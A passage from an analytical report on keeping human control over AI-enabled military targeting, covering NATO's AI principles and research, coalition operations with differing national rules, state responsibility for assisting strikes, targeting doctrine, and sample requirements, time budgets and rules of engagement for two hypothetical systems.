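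Enforcement is harder still, because a supplier usually cannot see what happens on a classified network and may have to trust the customer it is trying to restrain. Its strongest remedy is to withdraw the software, perhaps while soldiers are relying on it. The customer can also turn to a competitor with looser terms. Under NSPM-11, agency heads must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policy. They can grant exceptions for up to a year at a time, so a company with a model no competitor can match may have some bargaining power.

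Terms about information are more likely to survive. System A's supplier could state that it has tested the classifier on three models of tank in clear weather, provide error rates for each new version and promise to report defects it discovers later. Nothing in NSPM-11 prevents this, because the supplier could not switch anything off and would make changes only with the government's approval. Such terms would also support the 2020 principle that every AI capability should have well-defined uses and tests that cover them, and would give the senior reviewers evidence that the department might otherwise struggle to obtain. The supplier could not stop a commander from launching System A in a snowstorm, but an investigator could use the supplier's statement about testing to establish what the commander had reason to expect.

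## NATO policy and operations among allies with different rules

Any limits the Pentagon keeps or drops also affect the other 31 members of NATO, because allied forces share bases, networks and information about targets. NATO's own policy on military AI gives the allies shared principles but does not set a common rule on when a person must approve a strike.

### How NATO makes policy and whom it binds

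NATO adopts policy by consensus, without a vote, so any of the 32 allies can block a text. This favours general wording. A sentence about the human role has to be acceptable to both the United States, which avoids the word "control", and the Netherlands, which has accepted "meaningful human control". They can agree on "appropriate" judgment much more easily than on a minimum number of minutes per target.

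In NATO's AI strategy of October 2021, the allies and NATO committed to six principles for the AI they develop and consider for deployment. The commitment is political, and no court enforces it. The principles "do not affect or supersede existing obligations", national or international, and the strategy describes them as a baseline. An ally can therefore set stricter rules than NATO's, but it cannot cite the principles to justify something its own law forbids. NATO has published only summaries of this strategy and of the documents that followed it, so the full texts may contain more.

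National governments also keep ultimate command of their forces. They give a NATO commander authority over a brigade for certain tasks, and they can take it back.

NATO can set stricter requirements for systems it owns. The 2021 strategy requires NATO to assess risks or impacts before deploying AI. The revised strategy of July 2024 likewise separates the "NATO Enterprise", meaning the alliance's staffs, commands and agencies, from the capabilities of individual allies. It calls for expanding AI in national forces through the NATO Defence Planning Process, in which the alliance agrees with each ally which forces that ally should provide.

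| System | Who decides what people must do | What NATO adds |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting software that NATO buys for its own headquarters | NATO's commands and agencies, under policies that all allies accepted | A risk or impact assessment before deployment, and the six principles |
| System A in a national brigade | The owner's government | A political commitment to the six principles |
| System A in a brigade lent to a NATO commander | The owner's government, though the NATO commander can add limits | The same commitment, and rules of engagement that the allies approve for the operation |
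| System C | The owner's air force | The same commitment, because the principles cover every type of AI |

### What the six principles ask of people

Four of the principles mostly restate duties that allies already have, or that any competent project team would accept.

| Principle | What the allies committed to | What someone has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Develop and use AI in line with national and international law | Apply the law on attacks, and the ally's own law, to each use |
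| Explainability and traceability | Make AI "appropriately understandable and transparent" | Keep records that let a reviewer find out why System B proposed a farmhouse |
| Reliability | Give each application explicit, well-defined uses, and test it within them | Write down where System A may operate, and refuse to launch it elsewhere |
| Bias mitigation | Take proactive steps to minimise unintended bias | Check whether System B proposes people from one ethnic group more often on equally weak evidence |

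NATO's principle of lawfulness refers to national law, which differs between allies. Two allies using the same munition in the same area can both comply with the principle, even if one uses it in a way that the other's national law prohibits.

Under NATO's principle of responsibility and accountability, allies are to develop and use AI with "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and "clear human responsibility shall apply". The first phrase closely follows the Pentagon's 2020 principles. It does not specify what level is appropriate or whose judgment is meant, since only the responsibility is explicitly human. The wording therefore does not rule out software supplying the judgment while a person merely answers for the result, although most allies would probably reject that idea.

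"Clear" is the more useful word because it implies that a force assigns responsibility before anyone uses the system, as Britain's rulebook already requires. If a strike goes wrong and investigators have to work out who was in charge, responsibility was not clear.

None of this requires a person to approve each strike. In Devitt's reading, command can satisfy the principle without constant direct control of the system. A commander who sets System A's search area and time limit, and who is accountable for the launch, would therefore have done what NATO asks. This seems to be a correct reading of the text.

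NATO's principle has a weakness, because a force can name as responsible somebody who had no chance of preventing the mistake. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*, add a condition that NATO left out, which is that people should be held accountable only if they had enough ability, authority and autonomy to control the situation. System B's officer has the authority to reject a target but may lack the ability. An ally could still declare that officer responsible and claim to have met NATO's principle. The ally's critics would have to argue that giving one person 120 targets a shift is not appropriate "care".

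NATO's governability principle requires people to develop and use a system according to its intended functions. The system must allow for "appropriate human-machine interaction" and let people detect and avoid unintended consequences. People must also be able to take steps, "such as disengagement or deactivation", if the system shows unintended behaviour.

System A has a detection problem that comes before the question of an abort button. Without a video link, nobody knows that the munition is diving at a tractor, and a second munition may already be in the air. The owner could send a drone to film every impact and argue, as under the Pentagon's similar principle, that stopping further launches is enough. The words "such as" in NATO's principle support that argument by making deactivation only one example of a possible step. But an ally that took the word "avoid" seriously would want a way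 to intervene before the first impact.

The duty to detect and avoid unintended consequences applies even when a system behaves as intended. If System A strikes a tank while refugees are walking past it, the munition has behaved as its designers intended, and a reviewer who looked only for malfunctions would find nothing wrong. The duty therefore implies checks on who is in the area as well as checks on the classifier.

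System B meets most of these requirements easily because anyone can switch the software off. Its owner also needs a way to recall approvals, since the artillery may already have the targets it proposed an hour ago.

### The autonomy plan, the revised strategy and the review board

NATO's Autonomy Implementation Plan of October 2022 applies the six principles to autonomous systems that use AI. An older weapon that homes in on radar signals by fixed rules might count as autonomous without using AI. The principles would not cover such a weapon, but the law on attacks still would. NATO also undertook to align with the guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons that the CCW's parties endorsed in 2019.

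The plan's goals include allies deploying "systems of systems" together and managing "different levels of autonomy" effectively. It therefore accepts that levels will differ, but does not specify how a commander should manage two levels in one operation. It also does not ban any class of weapon or define how much human control is needed.

NATO kept the six principles unchanged when it revised its strategy in 2024. The revision was mainly a response to generative AI, which NATO said it was vital to use "as soon as possible" where applicable. NATO also listed accountability in human-machine teams as an issue that needed attention, and predicted that forces might have to retrain staff and embed technical experts more deeply in military operations. The strategy's most practical aim is a network of test centres that can determine whether an application is safe and complies with the principles.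 The centres should test under varied "technological, procedural and operational conditions". For System B, "procedural" conditions would include the officer's planned pace.

NATO gave its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board the job of turning the alliance's principles into concrete checks. Defence ministers set up the board in October 2022, and each ally can have a representative on it. In February 2023 the board began work on a certification standard for companies and public bodies, which was to include checks for the principles, notably governability, traceability and reliability. The board hoped to finish the standard by the end of that year.

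The work seems to have taken longer than planned. In July 2024 the revised strategy still referred to developing "a baseline recommendation of best practices" in testing and certification, and called for more assessment templates and review processes. A project team should therefore not assume that a NATO certificate exists for its type of system. Even if one does, it would not replace a state's own legal review.

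### Faster adoption and the purchase of Maven

NATO's main additions in 2025 were about adopting technology faster. At their summit in The Hague that June, the allies endorsed a Rapid Adoption Action Plan, which aims to bring new technology into service within 24 months. The plan covers technology in general and sets no new standard for human involvement.

NATO does not appear to have replaced its principles in 2026. In August, Oktenli's *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* (2026) still described the six principles and the autonomy plan as the framework for allied autonomous systems. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief published in November by the Estonian research centre ICDS, also assesses allied policies against the existing AI strategy.

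However, agreement on that strategy has weakened. According to ICDS, Europeans had assumed that American policy would stay within the shared principles, and that AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would comply with them. It argues that the second Trump administration has since set aside many of the strategy's underlying concerns in favour of speed. A European ministry that buys an American munition should now check for itself whether the weapon meets the principles. Changing the strategy also requires consensus, so Washington can block stricter wording and any European government can block looser wording.

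The best test of NATO's policy is a system that NATO itself owns. On 25 March 2025, NATO's communications agency finished buying a version of the Maven Smart System, the American targeting and intelligence software, from Palantir. The purchase took six months from when the requirement was stated. Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations, was to use the software.

When NATO announced the purchase, it said Maven would help commanders with intelligence, targeting and planning, and speed up decisions. It apparently did not say publicly who would approve a proposed target, what that person would have to check or how long they would have. Internal procedures may cover these points. Someone presumably still approves each target, since NATO's targeting doctrine, as Oktenli notes, is a deliberate, phased process built around the commander's decisions.

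But System B also has someone who approves each target. If NATO used such software at a multinational headquarters, an officer from one ally might approve a target for another ally's aircraft, using data from a third. Three national policies would apply, so NATO could not leave the officer's role to national policy. It would need to state how many proposed targets the officer may receive and which country's rules determine how much checking is enough.

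### What NATO's researchers found about human control

NATO's most detailed work on such questions is research. *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* is the final report of HFM-330, the task group whose description of human control appears earlier. The NATO Science and Technology Organization released the report, dated December 2025, on 14 January 2026.

The group worked for about four years and, according to Boardman and McNeish, included members from the United States, Britain, Germany, France, the Netherlands, Sweden and Australia. In their report, the members distinguish kinds of control by when people exercise it (in real time or beforehand), who exercises it (one person or several) and whether it is direct or indirect. They also separate planning and search algorithms from deep learning, generative AI and AI distributed over several machines.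 This separation is sensible because engineers cannot read a neural network the way they can read a route planner's rules. The group then used military scenarios, including one about an armed ground robot in a tunnel.

The report identifies 17 potential methods of securing human control, ranging from design guidelines to ways of measuring situational awareness and training for organisations, according to Nordic Defence Sector. A design guideline for System B might require the screen to show how old each piece of information is. To measure awareness, testers could freeze a simulation and ask the officer to say who is near the target. Training for the organisation would include the colonel who sets the pace.

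The group found no universal solution and hopes that others will develop the methods further. Each of the seventeen methods addresses part of the problem, and using all of them does not by itself make a system acceptable. A project still has to show that its own combination works.

The report also contains a "holistic bowtie model" intended to show how these methods affect one another. Flemisch and colleagues, several of whom belonged to the group, explain the reasoning behind it in detail. The diagram links one person working with one machine to progressively larger systems, from groups of machines to organisations, societies and the global environment. Users enlarge the layer they are studying but keep the others in view. Someone redesigning System B's screen would still have to consider who decides the number of targets per shift, since a new screen would not change that.

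The model also separates control by timescale. Tactical control is the most direct, operational control usually lacks real-time feedback, and strategic control has the widest and longest reach. For System A, an abort button would be tactical control. A ministry's decision whether to buy munitions with an abort button is strategic, and it determines whether that tactical control exists.

Flemisch and colleagues call the diagram a "rough mindmap" and leave many questions open, especially about how the people involved affect one another. It contains no thresholds, so a commander cannot use it to judge whether six minutes is enough. It can help a team notice that nobody has considered the colonel, but a good checklist might do that too. They judge the model by whether people find it useful.

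None of this is alliance policy, because the allies did not adopt the group's report as a commitment. A force that ignores all 17 methods breaks no NATO rule. The NATO Science and Technology Organization is a forum where member and partner countries choose to put their own resources into joint research. A researcher's membership does not commit their government either. For example, Americans helped to write a report on "meaningful human control", even though the United States rejects that phrase, as Oktenli points out.

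Flemisch and colleagues note in their chapter, citing the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, that control is relative. A system can be under the meaningful control of some people and still behave in a way that others find unacceptable, which matters a great deal for an alliance.

### A shared operation with System A

Suppose System A's owner and another ally, the partner, serve under one NATO commander. The owner's policy lets its officers launch System A without confirming each strike, while the partner's policy requires a person to confirm every target. The partner flies the surveillance drones, and the owner uses their pictures to decide where to place the search box.

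The partner's drone films five tanks in a valley, and the munition's owner launches it. Twenty minutes later, the munition destroys one of the tanks, which nobody has looked at since the drone filmed it. The partner has helped with a strike that its own forces could not have carried out.

Oktenli identifies three parties that could be responsible in such a case: the state whose weapon struck, the state whose sensors supplied the data, and the commander who configured the network. Oktenli argues that the chain of command does not settle which of them is responsible, because autonomous systems are meant to act faster than a commander can decide. This argument is only partly convincing for System A, because an officer decides on every launch and can check the partner's conditions then. It is much stronger where a network passes a detection straight to a munition already in flight.

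The same danger exists at a slower pace. Boardman and McNeish warn that people can keep control of each system and still lose control of the systems combined. The partner's crew controls its drone and the owner's officer controls the launch, but perhaps neither is responsible for checking how old the pictures are.

Before choosing an arrangement, the partner needs to settle what its own rule covers. A rule that "our forces confirm every target" may apply only to its own weapons, while a rule that it will "take part only in strikes that a person confirms" also covers the data it shares. Many national policies are unclear on this, and a liaison officer should not have to decide it during an operation.

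| Arrangement | How it would work | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest rule for everyone | A person confirms each System A strike | Every munition needs a link and an operator, and cannot strike if the link fails |
| Split tasks | The owner carries out strikes while the partner defends bases or watches another area | The commander has less flexibility, and the partner less influence over strikes |
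| National caveat | The partner's data may support a strike only if a person confirms the target | Staff must track which information carries the condition |
| Separate data | System A's planners never receive the partner's data | The planners know less, including about civilians |

Oktenli prefers applying the strictest rule to every ally. Before the allies field a shared system, each state would declare its threshold in machine-readable form. The system would apply the most restrictive threshold and log which one it used. The allies would also rehearse disagreements in exercises.

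The rule is simple and protects the partner well, but it can require extra munitions. If jamming breaks four links in ten, the owner must launch about 33 munitions to keep 20 under an operator's control. The rule also gives the most cautious ally a veto over a weapon that another country may own. Some national standards, such as "appropriate levels of human judgment", cannot be turned into a yes-or-no software setting the way "a person confirms each target" can. Allies can also be strict about different things, such as night attacks, target types or confirmation, so the shared system would have to combine all their limits. The log and the exercises are worth having under any of the four arrangements.

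**Splitting tasks** between allies avoids most arguments about whose rule applies. It suits allies whose forces operate in different places, but here the owner wanted the partner's help because the partner has the drones. Moving the drones to another valley would leave System A's commander with older pictures. If both forces feed one shared map, the partner's information may reach the owner's planners even when their tasks are separate.

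A national caveat is a restriction that a government places on what its forces may do in a multinational operation. Allies imposed many in Afghanistan, where some governments limited the regions in which their troops could fight. In coalition air campaigns, a national officer known informally as the "red card holder" can refuse to let their country's aircraft strike a target.

A caveat on data is harder to apply than one on aircraft, because staff merge reports. Suppose they combine four reports to locate each suspected tank, and 30% of all reports come from the partner. If the mix is random, about 76% of the locations will rely on at least one of the partner's reports (1 − 0.7⁴). Keeping the caveat on merged data would then restrict about three-quarters of the locations, while dropping it would leave the partner without protection.

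The caveat works better when it applies to the launch. Before each launch, the owner's officer would ask whether the search box depends on the partner's pictures. If so, the officer would either use a munition with a video link to confirm the target or get fresh pictures from the owner's drone. A liaison officer from the partner could check the answer. This takes minutes, but System A's launches are deliberate enough to allow the delay, and this approach is probably the best of the four for this pair of allies.

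Keeping the partner's data out of System A's planning gives the partner the cleanest record. With the same figures, however, only about 24% of the locations would stay unchanged, and the owner would have to rebuild the others from fewer reports, which could endanger civilians. If the partner's drone sees a column of refugees entering the box, withholding the picture protects a policy but puts the refugees at risk. An owner that could easily have obtained the picture but chose not to might also fail to take feasible precautions.

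The allies can reduce this drawback by separating information that helps to find targets from information that rules them out. The partner could withhold the positions of tanks but always pass on warnings about civilians, hospitals and friendly troops. A warning can still influence a strike, since the owner can use it to place the box safely, but few governments would object to that.

### The partner's legal exposure

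An attack can break the partner's policy without violating IHL. If System A lawfully destroys a tank, the fact that nobody confirmed the target does not by itself mean the partner assisted a violation. The partner's minister may still have to explain the episode to parliament, and a national statute could make the matter more serious.

If the strike is unlawful, however, an ally that assisted it may also be responsible. The usual starting point is Article 16 of the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. A state is responsible for aiding another state's wrongful act if it knows the circumstances of that act and the act would also be wrongful if the assisting state committed it. The International Court of Justice treated this rule as customary law in 2007, so it applies even if neither ally has joined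 a treaty containing it.

Lawyers disagree about how much the assisting state must know, and whether it must also intend to help with the violation. The commission's own commentary points towards intent, which would let most careless partners escape. Others think that knowledge is enough, at least when the violation is practically certain. The answer makes a large difference in cases like these:

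| What the partner knew when it sent the pictures | Likely exposure for assistance |
|---|---|
| Five tanks were in an empty valley, and the owner had followed its rules so far | Low, even if the munition then hit a lorry that nobody could have expected |
| 200 civilian vehicles were in the valley, and the owner planned to use System A there anyway | Serious, though the partner could dispute that it intended to help with an unlawful attack |
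| System A had hit tractors in this valley three times, and the owner had changed nothing | Higher with each strike, because the partner can no longer treat the next one as a surprise |

Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions may require more. The ICRC interprets the duty to "ensure respect" to mean that states must not assist violations and must do what they reasonably can to prevent violations by their partners. The United States and some other states dispute that the duty includes preventing other states' violations. Under the ICRC's interpretation, a partner that learned about the tractors would have to raise the matter with the owner, and should stop sending target data if it expected more unlawful strikes.

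The partner can also break the law directly. If its staff help to choose the target, they may be among "those who plan or decide upon an attack" under Article 57 and have to do everything feasible to verify the target. If they pass on week-old pictures as new, they are responsible for that failure, whatever the owner does next. Officers could face prosecution for aiding a war crime, although some courts require proof that they acted for the purpose of aiding it.

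Relying on an ally's data also carries risks. In June 2015 Dutch aircraft bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, and the explosions killed at least 70 civilians. A Dutch commission of inquiry concluded in January 2025 that the Netherlands had depended too heavily on its coalition partners' information. A pilot carried out the attack, so having a person confirm it would not have been enough without that person knowing what surrounded the factory.

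Before sending any pictures for the operation with System A, the partner should therefore get written answers about which weapons will use the pictures, how old the pictures may be at launch, who will check for civilians and how soon the owner will report a mistake. It should also keep the power to stop the feed. Written assurances give the partner's officers something specific to compare with the drone pictures, but they do not protect a partner that has good reason to disbelieve them.

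## Writing the human role into doctrine, requirements and orders

An ally can give such answers only if its own crews have definite instructions. The phrase "appropriate human judgment" is too vague to guide a crew when a vehicle that may be a tank appears on the screen. Someone has to translate it into doctrine that assigns decisions to particular posts, system requirements that engineers can test, and rules of engagement that set limits for one operation.

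These documents bind people to different degrees. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the main American doctrine on choosing and attacking targets, is authoritative, but commanders may depart from it when they judge that exceptional circumstances require it. The U.S. Air Force's *AFI14-417* (2026), an instruction on targeting work at unit level, is harder to set aside because a unit has to request a waiver through its chain of command. A limit on how many proposals System B's officer receives therefore belongs in an instruction or an order. If it were only in doctrine, the colonel under pressure to produce targets could set it aside by judging the circumstances exceptional, without anyone else's approval.

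### The targeting process, phase by phase

The American joint targeting cycle has six phases, which can overlap. The commander's military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, has a general duty to advise on the law of war, the rules of engagement and decisions about targets. The last column below applies that duty to each phase, and the third column suggests work that software could do without taking over the decision.

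| Phase | Who decides | What AI may supply | Where a lawyer advises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Aims and guidance | The joint force commander sets priorities, criteria for identifying targets and who may approve them | Forecasts of how the enemy might react | Whether the criteria and delegations are lawful |
| 2. Target development | Staffs nominate targets; the commander or a delegate approves a ranked list | Detections, links between reports, proposed targets | Whether each target is a military objective |
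| 3. Capabilities analysis | Planners recommend a weapon or another response | Estimates of damage to the target and its surroundings | Precautions and expected civilian harm |
| 4. Decision and force assignment | Commanders decide and assign units | Matches between targets and available units | Allies' caveats and other restrictions |
| 5. Mission planning and execution | Unit commanders and crews | Routes, updated positions, warnings about civilians | Anything that has changed since approval |
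| 6. Combat assessment | Staffs judge the result; the commander decides whether to strike again | Comparisons of images from before and after | Suspected civilian harm or violations |

Much of System B's human role depends on the first phase, long before the officer sees a target. If the commander's guidance lets a captain approve buildings as targets and sets no standard for evidence, a better screen will not make up for that guidance.

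The doctrine also separates deliberate targeting, which produces planned targets, from dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that staffs did not select in time for the current cycle. Dynamic targeting usually happens within the current 24 hours. Its steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Between launch and impact, System A performs all of these steps except assess, so its commander has to make every decision about the attack before launch.

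System B can serve both kinds of targeting, and its officer needs a procedure for each. In deliberate strikes, military lawyers review the compiled intelligence throughout the process, according to a CBS News account of American airstrikes. There is time for this when the target is a bunker on tomorrow's target list, but when it is a rocket launcher that will move in ten minutes, the lawyer may have time for only one question. The staff should therefore settle the common legal problems in advance.

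Software can also merge the phases. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes requests for AI to choose weapons for a set of targets and then plan the attacks. Conventional planning involves many people with different expertise, who check one another's work. If System B's next version covered phases 2 to 4 in one step, nobody would check the output between phases, for example by asking why a farmhouse needed a 500 kg bomb. The staff could keep that check by making the software stop after each phase until a named person had accepted its output.

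### The American revision of 2026

The Pentagon approved a revised version of its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. It has not released the text, so public knowledge of the revision still rests largely on a June report by Bloomberg, which had seen internal documents. According to Amoussou's (2026) summary of that report in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, existing procedures assume that a human operator begins each action, while the revision envisages systems in which AI could begin some steps under human supervision. Wondrasek (2026), in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, quotes the wording as "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

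Wondrasek concludes that a human will no longer always pull the trigger. The quoted words don't establish that, because "actions" could mean several things:

- turning a drone's camera towards a suspected launcher
- adding a farmhouse to an officer's list
- assigning an artillery battery to a target
- firing unless somebody objects.

System B already does the second. Only the last removes the human decision to attack, and a weapon that did this would normally still need senior review under Directive 3000.09, which doctrine cannot override. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously, and that military leaders control each engagement. This is compatible with the new wording if it refers to earlier steps or future systems. Retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman drew a similar distinction, telling Task & Purpose that America's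 adversaries, unlike its own forces, were trying to replace people, for example with weapons that fire automatically when a sensor detects movement.

The revision also reportedly warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". The warning is sensible, but an officer cannot follow it without knowing how much reliance is too much.

The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) reports that the service released new targeting doctrine on 1 May. The doctrine incorporates updates from the joint publication, including 50 revised definitions, and adds requirements on reducing civilian harm. The *Quarterly*'s summary of the changes does not mention actions initiated by AI, so the passage that attracted attention may be a small part of the joint revision, or one that the Air Force has not adopted.

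### NATO's version

NATO's targeting doctrine, AJP-3.9, has a similar six-phase cycle, so allied staffs can work together without learning a new process. One political difference is that the North Atlantic Council, on which every ally has a seat, approves the types of target that a NATO commander may attack. Governments therefore take part in the first phase, though they do not see each proposal.

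NATO (2016), an edition that has since been replaced, printed reservations from the United States. American forces conduct joint targeting only against an adversary named in an approved plan or order, while the NATO text allowed for a wider range of actors. The United States also did not accept the wording of a paragraph under which forces should choose, between targets of similar military value, the one with the least risk of collateral damage.

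A difference like that becomes a software setting once a headquarters uses a system like System B. Engineers could set the system to rank the safer of two similar targets first, or to rank by military value alone, and an officer working down the list might never learn which they had chosen. The commander should make that choice in phase 1 and put it in writing.

US and European doctrine still leaves much of the human role for units to define. The Modern War Institute at West Point says that doctrine on using AI in the US Army's targeting method, which brigades and divisions follow, is underdeveloped. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026) urges European forces to develop clear frameworks for meaningful human control in automated targeting. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, offers units five draft procedures because formal doctrine does not yet provide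 them.

### Requirements for System A

Engineers need something they can test. The NATO research group HFM-330 drafted sample requirements for each of the six dimensions of human control, which an earlier NATO team had developed. The drafts contain blanks such as "[sufficient time]". Each project has to fill these in and add acceptance tests, many of them with real users in live or simulated conditions, according to Boardman and McNeish. For a System A with a video link and an abort control, the team might fill them in like this:

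| Dimension | Value for System A | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | The operator can abort a strike, delay it, move the search or end it | Operators use each option in simulated flights |
| Ability to change behaviour | Box of at most 5 km by 5 km; search of at most 30 minutes; three tank models only | Testers jam satellite navigation and show the munition lorries, wrecks and other tanks |
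| Time | At least 15 seconds between the alert and impact | 95% of trained operators abort in time when a civilian appears unexpectedly |
| Understanding of the situation | Images of the whole box less than 10 minutes old at launch, then live video | Operators find at least 95% of the people and vehicles in test scenes |
| Understanding of the system | The screen shows the chosen target, the time left and the state of the link | Testers freeze a simulation and ask what the munition is doing |
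| Ability to predict | Operators know what it will do in ten set situations, including a lost link | Operators answer all ten correctly before they qualify |

The 15 seconds are the time the munition takes to reach the tank if it alerts the operator and starts its dive 900 metres away, at 60 metres per second. The video and the abort command each take a second to travel, the operator needs six seconds to see a problem and one to press the button, and the munition needs 2.5 seconds to pull away. That totals 11.5 seconds, leaving 3.5 to spare. If operators need ten seconds to see a problem at dusk, the total is 15.5 and the abort comes too late. The engineers could then start the dive from 1,200 metres, which gives 20 seconds, or the army could forbid launches at dusk.

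The abort link needs a lot of testing. If it works 60 times out of 60, the testers can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 5% of the time. To show a failure rate below 1% with the same confidence, they need 299 successes in a row. They can run most of these tests without destroying munitions by using the real radio in simulated flights.

The team also has to specify what happens when the link fails. If the signal drops during the search, the team could require the munition to stop looking for targets and wait up to 60 seconds for the signal to return. If the signal does not return, the munition would fly to the point the operator chose before launch, disarm itself and come down. If the signal drops during a dive, the munition would pull away unless fewer than 2.5 seconds remain before impact and it no longer can.

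An enemy with a jammer could then defeat every munition, which is a serious drawback. The owner might prefer to let the munition continue if the operator had already confirmed the tank on video. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could keep pursuing a selected target after losing their link, according to Just Security. Continuing is defensible in an empty desert, where the operator's choice of target should remain valid for a few seconds. Near civilians, it would violate the sample legal review's condition that the munition break off, so the army would have to go back to the reviewer before allowing it.

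Equipment that meets these requirements allows human control, but a tired crew with three munitions in the air may not exercise it.

### When control in advance is the only kind

Those 15 seconds are useless without a working link, and too short if the operator has too many munitions to watch or needs longer to understand the scene. In such cases, people have to exercise control beforehand. Boardman and McNeish list the means: limits on time, place and behaviour, set responses to particular situations, and criteria for aborting or disabling the system.

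Control in advance depends on a forecast, so one of HFM-330's sample requirements covers the commander's understanding of the "likely future situation" in which the system will act unsupervised. That understanding takes more than a recent picture, because the picture ages during the search. Images that are ten minutes old at launch are 40 minutes old at the end of a 30-minute search. If two civilian vehicles enter the search area every minute, 80 could have arrived since the images were taken. A commander who wants no strike to rest on images more than ten minutes old could launch within two minutes of the last picture and limit the search to eight minutes.

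Preset responses need their own tests. For example, "Break off if anyone is within 100 metres of the tank" works only if the software can recognise people, which System A's classifier may not do because it learned to recognise tanks.

Sometimes people can exercise control only in advance, either because the threat leaves too little time, as with a missile that arrives in 20 seconds, or because of an earlier choice. For example, a ministry may have bought munitions without a link to save money, or a brigade may have given one operator eight munitions. The project file should record which cause applies, because money or more operators could restore live control in the second case.

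### The time budget for System B

System B's officer receives 120 proposals in a 720-minute shift, which leaves six minutes for each. Suppose trials show that a proper check takes nine minutes. One officer can then check 80 proposals properly, but not the other 40. The commander has to add an officer or cap the proposals at 80 per shift.

Even 80 checks is too high an estimate, because the officer also needs time to eat, hand over and answer the telephone. If these take 90 minutes, the remaining 630 minutes are enough for 70 checks. Two officers could do 140.

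Adding a second officer lets the headquarters keep its pace and leaves some time for difficult targets. The two can also consult each other about a doubtful building. This is better if many of the targets are urgent, such as launchers firing at a town. But trained officers are scarce, two people may apply different standards, and a colonel who learns that the pair can handle 140 targets may ask for that many.

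A cap costs nothing and can start tonight. It suits a slow campaign against fixed targets, such as warehouses, because they will still be there tomorrow. But somebody has to choose which 70 proposals the officer sees. If the software's ranking decides, it in effect rejects 50 targets that no person has looked at, possibly including the launcher about to fire. The staff should set the ranking rules and regularly check a sample of the proposals the officer doesn't see.

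If no second officer is available, the commander should impose the cap until one arrives. Faster checks would be a third option, but only if a trial showed that officers still caught as many errors.

The nine-minute average also depends on the mix of targets. Suppose a vehicle takes four minutes to check and a building takes 14. A list with 60 of each averages nine minutes per check. If the software starts to propose 90 buildings and 30 vehicles, the same 120 proposals need 1,380 minutes, more than the 1,260 that two officers have. Capping the minutes of checking is therefore safer than capping the number of proposals. Someone also has to keep measuring how long checks take. *Beyond Targeting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends data and evaluation support teams at the American combatant commands, which could take these measurements.

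Proposals also arrive in bursts. If 30 come in an hour, two officers can check only about 13, and the rest go out of date in the queue. The rule should be that an unchecked proposal lapses.

Real campaigns can move much faster. In the war with Iran, software including Palantir's Maven Smart System helped American forces use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours, according to a sworn Pentagon declaration reported by Just Security. That is one target every 2.9 minutes. At nine minutes each, the checks would take 300 hours, which would require four officers on duty around the clock. A large headquarters can easily find four officers, so the figures are not evidence that anybody skipped a check, but they are a reason for an investigator to ask how many people were checking. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate,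 critics warn* that critics at a hearing in Washington raised a similar concern.

### Sample rules of engagement

Rules of engagement can be stricter than the legal review, and they should also specify who may relax them. For System A, they might read:

1. Launch only against the three approved models of tank, inside a box that the battalion commander has approved for this launch.
2. If civilians could reach the box, end the search within ten minutes of the latest images of the whole box.
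3. If the images show any civilian, one operator must watch each munition throughout its flight. The operator must abort if a civilian is within 200 metres of the target, or if in doubt about what the target is.
4. If the link fails, the munition breaks off. Only the brigade commander may order another setting, in writing, for one launch, after legal advice, and never when the images show civilians.
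5. The approval ends when the search ends or when anyone reports civilians entering the box.

For System B:

1. Decide on each target separately. If the officer has not decided, nobody may strike.
2. Before approving a target, look at one source that the software did not use, and check its date. For a building, find evidence from the last six hours that the enemy is using it.
3. Record a first opinion before the screen shows the software's confidence score, and give the reason for the decision in one sentence.
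4. Send each officer no more than 630 minutes of checking per shift. Unchecked proposals lapse after an hour.
5. Consult the legal adviser about every building and every strike likely to kill civilians.
6. An approval lapses after two hours. The firing unit must call the officer if the scene has changed.
7. Only the brigade commander may relax rule 4, for one shift at a time, with a written reason.

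The third rule for System B adapts proposals by Eli Talbert, which Wondrasek describes. Talbert would also separate the analyst who finds a target from the commander who authorises the attack. At half a minute per target, writing the sentence for 70 targets takes 35 minutes a shift, so the nine-minute check has to include the writing time.

### How loose wording shrinks the human role

Each phrase on the left could appear in an order that a careful staff officer wrote in good faith.

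| Loose wording | What it permits |
|---|---|
| "Engage armoured vehicles in the area" | A strike on an armoured ambulance, in an area that nobody has drawn on a map |
| "An operator will monitor the munition" | One person watching eight screens, with no abort button |
| "Use current imagery" | A strike after lunch based on a picture from breakfast |
| "Confirm the target where practicable" | No confirmation at all, because there is always jamming or a hurry |
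| "An officer will review the target list" | One click that approves 120 targets |
| "Targets stand unless an officer objects" | Approval of everything that arrives while the officer is asleep |

Commanders have good reason to like such phrases, because precise rules fail in situations their drafters did not expect. If the enemy shoots down the only reconnaissance drone, the second rule for System A could prevent a launch while tanks overrun a friendly position. The sample rules should therefore let a named commander lift that limit for a single launch, as they already do for the link setting. Under a vague rule, anyone could make such an exception at any time without leaving a record.

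Orders also have to specify the mode in which a weapon operates. The Turkish manufacturer STM says that a human operator carries out its Kargu-2 drone's strikes, but a 2021 United Nations report detailed the drone's possible use in Libya to attack convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator. STM disputes that the drone acted autonomously. If a munition has both operator-controlled and autonomous modes, an order that names only the munition leaves the choice of mode to whoever last changes the settings.

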